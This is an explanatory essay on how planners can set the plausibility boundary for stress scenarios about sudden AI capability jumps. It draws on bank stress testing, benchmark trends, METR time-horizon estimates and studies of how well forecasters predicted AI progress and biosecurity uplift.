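# How to set the plausibility boundary in stress scenarios for sudden AI capability jumps

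## What it means for a scenario to be plausible enough to plan for

A stress scenario is a hypothetical set of adverse events that an organisation uses to test whether it, or the wider system around it, would cope. The best-known examples come from bank supervision. The US central bank's 2026 stress test assessed 32 large banks against a hypothetical global recession (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 percent, while house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent. The central bank uses the scenario to estimate each bank's losses and remaining capital. Governments and companies also use stress scenarios for epidemics, power cuts and cyberattacks, and some now use them for sudden advances in artificial intelligence.

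Planners cannot prepare for every shock, so a scenario designer has to draw a line, called the plausibility boundary, between the shocks they prepare for and those they set aside as too unlikely or too far-fetched. "Too unlikely" and "too far-fetched" are different reasons for excluding a shock, and much of the confusion about where to draw the line comes from treating them as the same.

A stress scenario describes a course of events that nobody needs to expect, whereas a forecast tries to say what will happen, or how likely it is, and can eventually be judged against events. The Federal Reserve published its own scenario with a warning that it was not a forecast. The Fed's 2026 test was worth running if it showed which banks would have run short of capital, even if American unemployment never comes near 10 percent.

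A stress scenario still depends on a forecast for its starting point. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, defines an adverse scenario in its guidance *Stress testing* (2026) as conditions "significantly more negative than a baseline scenario". In the EU-wide bank tests, the baseline comes from projections by central-bank staff. If the designer misjudges the baseline, the adverse scenario will be wrong too, however carefully they chose the distance between the two. For AI, the baseline is the expected pace of progress, which is disputed.

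### Severe but plausible

Supervisors call a good scenario "severe but plausible", meaning harsh enough to test resilience and credible enough to act on. Severity is the easier half. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the size of the stress event relative to some reference, such as past crises or the range of possible future outcomes, and separates it from the losses that banks then suffer. A very harsh scenario may barely affect a bank that has no exposure to it, and a rise in interest rates can hurt the economy while improving banks' lending margins. The same caution applies to AI, where a modest gain in ability might do more harm in a week than an enormous one does in years.

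Severity and plausibility are in tension. A board learns nothing from a mild scenario, but it will not spend money on one it finds absurd. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) gives no figure for either requirement, but it expects anyone who leaves a material risk out of the scenarios to explain and document the omission. Lack of precedent is not a sufficient reason, because the guidance allows for scenarios with no basis in past events where new vulnerabilities have appeared or the historical data contain no severe crisis. Supervisors learned this from the global financial crisis, which exposed weaknesses in stress testing that an earlier set of principles, from 2009, was written to address.

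### Possible, plausible, probable

Professional scenario writers often use "probability", "possibility" and "plausibility" interchangeably. Van der Helm (2006) argued in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* that the field would do better work if it kept them apart. Jewell and Cherp (2023) offer a way to do so in *The feasibility of climate action*.

- An outcome is **possible** if it could happen at all, including through discoveries that nobody has yet made.
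- It is **plausible** if it could happen under assumptions that fit together and rest on existing knowledge.
- Its **probability** is how likely it is, once one has allowed for what the people involved will probably choose to do.

Jewell and Cherp use the example of a woman called Anna crossing a lake. Her crossing is plausible if we assume that she buys a boat and takes sailing lessons. It is probable that she crosses soon if she already has a boat, can sail it and needs something from the other shore. One could add that her crossing in a craft nobody has invented is merely possible. Calling the crossing plausible doesn't indicate how likely Anna is to buy the boat. This causes problems because, as Jewell and Cherp also found, writers use "plausible" for anything from "likely" to "doable".

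Bank supervisors tend to interpret "plausible" as "likely". Figueres and colleagues describe plausibility as the likelihood of an extreme event, which economists have formal ways to measure. On this reading, the boundary is a probability threshold, and more severe scenarios are less plausible, since a deeper recession sits further out in the tail of the forecast. People who disagree can then argue over the same distribution, but only if they have one. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, warns against assuming that reliable probabilities are always available. He is especially wary of turning expert opinion into probabilities without evidence that the experts are good at the particular question. One of the climate surveys he cites found that the experts' stated beliefs violated the rules of probability.

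Many scenario planners instead use "plausible" to mean that a scenario has a coherent causal story. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) defines a scenario as plausible enough when there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable", which is separate from whether it is probable, consistent or desirable. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire defends using plausibility rather than probability by drawing on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, whose theory centers on extreme outcomes and what people can imagine. On this reading, a shock falls inside the boundary if someone can explain step by step how it would happen, with some evidence for each step and no contradiction between them. Unlike a frequency count, this test works for events that have never happened.

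Its weakness is that a good story can be a poor bet. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture and less likely to come true exactly as told. Suppose a story has four steps, and each has an even chance of happening once the one before it has happened. The chance of the whole story is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or one in sixteen, although no single step looked doubtful. The arithmetic also cuts the other way. Several different stories may end in the same damage, and a planner who rejects each of them as unlikely can miss that the damage itself is not.

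*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people imagine more extreme futures when asked for "plausible" ones than when asked for "probable" ones. The participants, 264 graduates recruited online, studied diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. They then gave a high and a low value for each, several months to a year ahead. One group was asked for "probable" values, another for "plausible" ones, and another for "surprising" ones.

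For house prices, which started from a median of about £264,000, the average gap between high and low figures was £66,000 to £85,000 under "probable", £83,000 to £100,000 under "plausible" and £174,000 to £213,000 under "surprising", depending on how complicated a diagram people saw. The difference between "plausible" and "probable" was small for house prices and statistically indistinguishable from zero for COVID-19 deaths. The participants were members of the public, not professional planners, and their COVID-19 answers varied widely. Still, the result suggests that asking a committee for "plausible" scenarios may do little to widen the range it considers. It seems better to ask first what would surprise people, and only then whether it could happen.

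*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, a 2014 survey of the history of both terms, rejects the choice between them and argues for richer combinations of the two. *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) reports no consensus on what the word means, and distinguishes using plausibility to limit scenarios from using it to open up thinking about the future. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) make the most practical proposal. In *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, they treat plausibility as a mixture of likelihood and a judgement about the knowledge behind it, and recommend stating both openly, with the likelihood as a range instead of a single number.

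For AI scenarios, it works well to begin by explaining what would cause the shock, then give a range for its probability and say how good the evidence is. A probability below 1 percent based on decades of data is a very different reason for leaving a shock out from the same probability based on a hunch. If the designer leaves the shock out, anyone can then see whether it was too unlikely, too far-fetched or just poorly understood.

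### The four links of an AI shock

A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the recent trend would produce over the same period. Fast progress that continues at its usual pace is therefore not a jump, though it may still catch an organisation unprepared.

A capability jump causes harm only through the events that follow it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a causal chain with five stages: developers build a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event leads to wider impacts. Planners can merge the last two stages, which leaves four.

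1. **The gain.** An AI system becomes able to do something that the trend did not lead people to expect.
2. **Access.** Particular people or organisations get hold of it, whether by public release, by theft or because they built it.
3. **Use.** Someone does something with it that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident.
4. **Damage.** Losses follow, at first for the immediate victims and then perhaps for many others.

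In one scenario, a new model finds serious flaws in banking software much faster than any earlier model, criminals obtain the model and attack a payment network, and customers of several banks cannot pay their bills for a week. Four people in a planning meeting might all call this implausible for different reasons. The first doubts that a model could improve so much in a few months. The second accepts the improvement but expects the developer to keep the model locked away. The third thinks criminals have easier ways to make money. The fourth, who runs the payment network, believes the backup system would be working within an hour.

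Each doubt needs a different kind of evidence. Measurements of AI progress are evidence about the gain but not about the backup system, which needs a technical test. If the scenario was excluded because nobody believed in the gain, designers should reconsider it as soon as a model with that ability is released. If it was excluded because the backup is sound, the same release may change little, unless the model can also defeat the backup. A designer who writes down only "implausible" won't know a year later which news should change the decision. So for an AI shock, the explanation that the Basel Committee expects for an excluded risk should name the link in doubt.

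The chain fits misuse and accidents best. It can be shorter in financial markets, because investors may sell shares when a new capability is announced, before anyone outside the developer has access. Some AI shocks do not start with a jump, such as a fall in share prices because progress disappoints.

### Two ways to get the boundary wrong

A scenario designer can exclude a shock that later happens. Betz gives an example from climate science. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on model simulations, even though the models were known to omit the melting of the polar ice sheets. Melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica has since measurably raised sea levels. The panel had treated an outcome that no model had shown to be possible as if it had been shown to be impossible.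 Planners make the same mistake when they exclude an AI capability only because no system has yet demonstrated it.

The opposite error is to spend scarce effort on a shock that never comes. While CERN was planning and building the Large Hadron Collider, physicists seriously discussed whether it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group concluded that no consistent physics would allow this, and the collider has since run for years without such a disaster. The review took little effort compared with what was at stake, so it would be harsh to call it wasted. But Betz points out that even this careful argument had a gap, since refuting every stated hypothesis does not rule out one that nobody has thought of. A planner who requires proof that a shock is impossible before setting it aside will therefore never set any aside, and will use up the planning budget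 long before reaching the end of the list.

Moving the boundary outwards to include less likely scenarios makes omissions rarer but wasted effort more common, so how far to move it depends on how much harm each would do. Hindsight is a poor guide to either. A shock with a 2 percent chance of happening each year has about an 82 percent chance of not happening in a decade, so preparing for it will usually look like a waste even when it was right. An omission is obvious once the shock happens. This difference probably leads organisations to prepare well for shocks like the last one that surprised them, and to lose interest in preparing for others.

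### Why AI is a hard case

Planners who worry about recessions can look back over many decades and many countries, but the record for general-purpose AI covers only a few years. The tests also change, because researchers replace them with harder ones once models score close to full marks. To establish the trend from which a jump would depart, planners have to combine results from tests that were never designed to match. The strongest models may also be ones that their developers have not released. In that case, the gain has already happened by the time outsiders learn of it, and a planner who watches only public products will mistake the capability of the released models for that of the strongest ones.

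Organisations can use three established practices to cope with such uncertainty. In a stress test, analysts calculate how a specified shock would affect an organisation's finances or operations. In a wargame, people play the decision-makers in an unfolding crisis and face the consequences of their choices. In a red-team exercise, skilled testers act as an adversary and attack a real system, or an AI model, to find its weaknesses.

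## How large past jumps in AI capability have been

Measuring a capability jump requires measuring the recent trend first. The most convenient scale for this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, built by the research group Epoch AI. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks used to test AI models) into one number, so models released years apart can be compared. The points have no natural meaning, so it is hard to tell whether a gain of five is large. Converting points into time makes gains easier to judge.

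### Expressing a jump as time

The conversion takes one line:

jump = (new score − previous record) ÷ yearly trend − time since the previous record

The division gives the time the trend would have needed to produce the gain. The formula then subtracts the time since the last record, because the trend already predicted progress over that period. A result of zero means the new model arrived on schedule, and a negative result means it was late.

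Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on the index. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The gain is therefore worth

5 ÷ 14 = 0.36 years, or about 4.3 months.

If we date GPT-6 Astra's record to September 2026, when it was also setting records in mathematics, the record was 1.3 to 2.3 months old when it was broken. The trend would have produced between a third and a half of the gain in that time, which leaves a jump of 2 to 3 months beyond the trend. An earlier date for the old record would make the jump smaller.

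The same calculation can be done for earlier record scores, using the scores and release dates that Epoch AI publishes for each model. The table below starts from GPT-5 Pro, which had the top score of 150.5 in October 2025, and compares each gain with the trend of 14 points a year.

| New record | Release | Gain (points) | Gain in days of trend | Days since last record | Jump (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
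| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 18, 2025 | 2.95 | 77 | 42 | +35 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 11, 2025 | 1.29 | 34 | 23 | +11 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | 1.13 | 29 | 56 | −27 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 5, 2026 | 2.06 | 54 | 28 | +26 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 23, 2026 | 3.38 | 88 | 49 | +39 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 9, 2026 | 5 | 130 | 40 to 69 | +61 to +90 |

GPT-5.3 Codex set a record but was still almost four weeks behind the trend. From GPT-5 Pro to Fable 5.2, the best score rose by about 23.5 points in 13 months, a rise that would have taken 20 months at the trend rate. The frontier gained about seven months on the trend, although no single step in the table gained more than three. An organisation that reviews its scenarios once a year should therefore base the size of the shock on a year of releases, not on a single one.

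These figures are imprecise. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170, a range equal to about ten months of progress at the trend rate. Models take many of the same tests, so the gap between two models is probably known more precisely than either score, but a jump worth only a few weeks of progress could easily be noise. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. In Epoch AI's later table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points.

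Another way to judge a jump is by how long rivals take to catch up. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A long lead can reflect slow rivals as well as a large leap, but GPT-4 is still the best candidate on the index for a jump that mattered for many months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took only about a week to roughly tie Fable 5.2, and had done so by the time *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on Epoch AI's own office tasks and found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

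### Why percentage scores exaggerate and hide jumps

Scores on single benchmarks show much larger jumps. On Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5 percent at launch in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, the best score was 8 percent when Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, and Anthropic has since reported 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2. Neither pair of scores is directly comparable, because Epoch AI revised the Tier 4 problems between the two results and Fable 5.2 used tools on the exam.

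Two Anthropic models show how much a benchmark percentage can differ from the Epoch index as a measure of progress. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than 10 percent on Tier 4 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent. On the Epoch index, the models differ by 11.4 points, which is just under ten months of progress at the trend rate, and they were released six and a half months apart. Fable 5 was therefore about three months ahead of the trend from Opus 4.5, a respectable gain but much smaller than the mathematics scores suggest.

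The reason is the shape of the curve that links ability to test scores. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. Suppose that on some benchmark a model with an index score of 155 gets half the answers right, and that the expected share of correct answers is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4 × (index score − 155))).

Models scoring 143, 149, 155, 161 and 167 would then get about 1, 8, 50, 92 and 99 percent. Each step is the same six points, or five months of trend, but a planner who watches only this benchmark will see little progress, then a sudden jump, then what looks like the end of progress. If the steep part of the curve is narrow, the whole jump can happen between two releases.

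All-or-nothing marking has a similar effect. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it completes the task in about 11 percent of attempts. The completion rate rises to 60 percent if the model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and to 90 percent if it gets each step right 99 percent of the time.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called abilities "emergent" if smaller models lack them and larger models have them, so that they could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their many examples included arithmetic problems on which scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps came from how the answers were scored. When they gave partial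 credit for nearly correct sums, the same models improved smoothly. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

Some jumps still appeared sudden in later work. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring rules. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. They used this to predict when the ability would emerge in models without that training, in some cases from models trained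 with a quarter of the computing power. It may therefore be possible to anticipate an apparently sudden ability, but only by running the right experiment beforehand.

The mirage argument is only partly reassuring for a stress scenario. Measures that give partial credit help designers see progress coming. But an attack that needs ten steps in a row either works or fails, and the harm to its victim is the same even if the attacker's success rate per step rose smoothly. Designers therefore need a continuous measure to follow the trend and an all-or-nothing measure to estimate when the damage could start.

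### A single step or a faster trend

A model can be far ahead of the old trend either because it is a one-off leap or because the trend has become steeper. After a one-off leap, progress returns to its former pace from a higher starting point. If the trend has become steeper, the gap from the old trend keeps widening, so a scenario that was severe in January may be ordinary by December.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the pace of AI progress using time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to an update from METR (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months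 from 2019 to 2025.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon, the length of tasks models can finish measured by how long they take a person, now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now grows tenfold in a year, up from a little more than threefold when it doubled every seven months. The size of a jump, measured in months of progress, therefore depends on which trend is used. A model with four times the previous record horizon is two doublings ahead, which equals 14 months of progress on the old trend and about seven on the new one.

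The speed of the trend is easier to establish than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error common to all models largely cancels when comparing two of them, but it matters a good deal to a planner who wants to know when models will manage a particular month-long task.

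Equal multiplications of an AI's time horizon are not always equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A scenario designer who treated the jump from 3 to 30 minutes as a year's progress would have overestimated it.

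Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The comparison involves different kinds of task, so it doesn't refute METR's measurements of well-defined software work. But it is a strong reason not to assume, in a scenario about messy office work, that capability will grow as fast as it does on benchmarks.

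The trend has become steeper before. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in the METR time horizon by 40 percent that October. Both breaks roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some accelerations in AI statistics don't require any company to speed up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the overall growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

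The most important recent evidence of a steeper trend comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff from August 12 to October 29. Its main published figure uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives that figure as 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

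METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, though it lacked decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation. It also warned that Anthropic's models may be overfitted to the benchmarks, meaning they do better on the tests than on similar new problems. Slow earlier progress at Anthropic could also have inflated the ratio. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, which gives that worry some support.

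Outsiders cannot check most of the case because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on hidden evidence. It added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are among the redactions. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the full report either. A factor of two is a reasonable central assumption for well-specified tasks at one company, but applying it to the whole industry or to every kind of work would be unwise.

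People who accept the numbers disagree about the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit a single step at the release of Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a step followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. With so few models, it is hard to exclude either a step alone or a step followed by faster progress, so a careful designer would run a version of the scenario for each.

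Whether a release counts as a jump can depend on the trend it is measured against. The recent slope on Anthropic's index is about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading of METR's graph. At that pace, Fable 5.2's five-point gain is worth 2.1 months instead of 4.3. Subtracting the age of the previous record puts the release between slightly late and three weeks early. Anthropic's index covers its own models, and a point on it may not equal a point on Epoch AI's index. Still, a release two to three months ahead of the two-year trend may have been roughly on time by the past year's trend.

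### How often other technologies have jumped

Two or three years of index scores are too few to show how often very large jumps happen. Older technologies have longer records, and the research group AI Impacts searched them for sudden jumps. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate happened at once, which is close to the measure used here. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 technological trends.

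Ten events each clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress on at least one measure. Nuclear weapons did so for explosive power per unit of weight, and the steamship *Great Eastern* for the size of ships. About 32 percent of the trends contained at least one such break, and breaks occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year. At that rate, someone following 20 unrelated trends would have roughly a 2 percent chance of seeing a break in any given year.

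This rate is probably too high for a technology picked at random, since AI Impacts looked for trends where people suspected breaks. It also concerns much larger jumps. A century of progress on the Epoch index would be 1,400 points, on a scale where the best model scores 174. Even the ten-year breaks that AI Impacts counted as moderate would be 140 points. The historical study therefore supports keeping a small probability for a jump far beyond the index's current range, but planners can learn almost nothing from it about jumps of six months or a year. AI's own short record is a better guide to those, though still a poor one.

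### Jumps in access

The formula can also go wrong because it measures what outsiders can see. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. If either company published its internal scores tomorrow, the public record would show a jump and share prices might move, even though no system had become more capable overnight. A scenario about market panic should begin at the disclosure, while one about a developer losing control of its own model should begin when the model first ran.

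The gap between announcement and access can be measured for some older models. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on December 20, 2024. According to Epoch AI's table, it opened the model to software developers on April 16, 2025, nearly four months later. Access can also differ between users on the same day. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted. An attacker who obtained Mythos would gain a great deal in those fields, even though the index would not change.

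Lower prices and faster models also widen access. Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor. In a simulation of office computer work, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For a criminal who runs thousands of attempts, cutting the time almost in half may matter more than the seven-point gain in score.

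Open weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own machines, are the clearest case. Developers cannot withdraw them after release, and users can strip out safeguards. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7 in June 2026. Closed models had first passed that level about seven months earlier, with Gemini 3 Pro. For anyone who depends on open models, the relevant previous record is the best one they could download. If thieves had stolen and published the weights of Claude Fable 5 at the end of that month, the best downloadable model would have gone from 152.7 to 161.0 in a single day, a gain that takes about seven months at the trend rate. This would have required no advance in AI, and the jump would have been more than twice the one Fable 5.2 made at the frontier.

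## Whether forecasters have underestimated AI progress

Scenario designers can take their baseline from a trend line or from AI forecasting tournaments and surveys. Forecasters usually give a median and a range, so a designer can use the median as the baseline and a point near the top of the range as the shock. If forecasters tend to underestimate progress, both the baseline and the shock will be too mild.

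Many people who follow AI think forecasters have underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd underestimated it too. But anyone who reviews old forecasts after a period of surprisingly fast progress is likely to find underestimates, so this result alone doesn't show a bias.

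### What would count as a bias

Forecasters are biased towards underestimation if outcomes exceed their median much more than half the time. They are overconfident if outcomes fall outside their stated range more often than they predicted. About one outcome in ten should fall outside a 90 percent range, with about half of those above it. Forecasters can have good medians and still give ranges that are far too narrow. Overconfidence may be the worse fault when setting the plausibility boundary, because the boundary lies near the edge of the range rather than near the median.

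A single question cannot reveal either fault. Events that forecasters give a 10 percent chance should happen about one time in ten, so one such event does not prove the forecasters wrong. The test needs many independent questions, where the answer to one does not largely settle the others.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The stated odds generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Good calibration overall therefore does not guarantee that forecasts about AI are reliable.

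### Exams and contests, 2021 to 2025

The best-known underestimate comes from a contest that the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind, who earn money for accuracy, predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected 12.7 percent and the best score was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1 percent and the best score was 68 percent. Both results lay in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than expected, while recognition of images altered to fool the model improved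 somewhat more slowly.

The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts closed. Until then the record had been about 7 percent, so if the result had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. The forecasters had expected steady improvement, but the record rose in a single jump. When a quantity moves in jumps, how accurate a forecast looks on a single date depends partly on luck.

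Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought there was a 40 percent chance that his MMLU range would have covered the outcome without the limit, but he did not think his MATH range would have. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a separate MATH forecast without the limit. The group gave only about a 25 percent chance to a score above 50.3 percent by 2026.

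Some forecasters did better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored forecasts for June 2023, including his own. The MATH record had reached 69.6 percent, slightly below his median forecast (at the 41st percentile), and the MMLU result was above his median (at the 66th percentile). The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5 percent, but Steinhardt estimated that combining two published models' methods would already have given 74.2 percent when they made the forecast. He had pointed this out publicly a year before he scored the forecasts.

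A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

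| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50 percent chance. The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were even further off. Steinhardt reports that in the opening round their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55 percent, a level that AI passed by June 2023. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, after the 50.3 percent result appeared.

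The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so their errors on AI did not come from a general pessimism about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

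Across all 38 questions, the typical participant failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, but it had no clear advantage over the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits mechanical rules. Still, a designer who replaces the trend with an expert panel's median should have a reason to expect the panel to do better.

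### Knowing the answers and doing the work

Two biology studies from the Forecasting Research Institute give opposing evidence on whether forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In one, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team.

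The forecasting error matters because the experts had tied their risk estimates to this ability. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached that level on the test. By the experts' reasoning, a planner who had used the lower figure because the ability seemed years away would have needed the higher one almost at once.

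The second study compared forecasts with people's performance in a laboratory instead of with test scores. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Beforehand, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters what percentage of novices would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The actual figures were 6.6 percent and 5.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

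If the two groups were about equal in size, only about nine people succeeded in total, too few to rule out a small benefit from AI. The results do rule out a success rate near 27 percent in the AI group, which would have meant about 20 successes in that group alone. The 17 virologists among the forecasters were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 percent for the AI group, compared with 16 percent among superforecasters.

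Forecasters therefore underestimated what AI could answer (the gain link of the four in an AI shock) and overestimated what beginners could do with the answers (the use link). Raising every forecast would have improved the first estimate and made the second worse. However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and the forecasters expected success rates to rise with later models.

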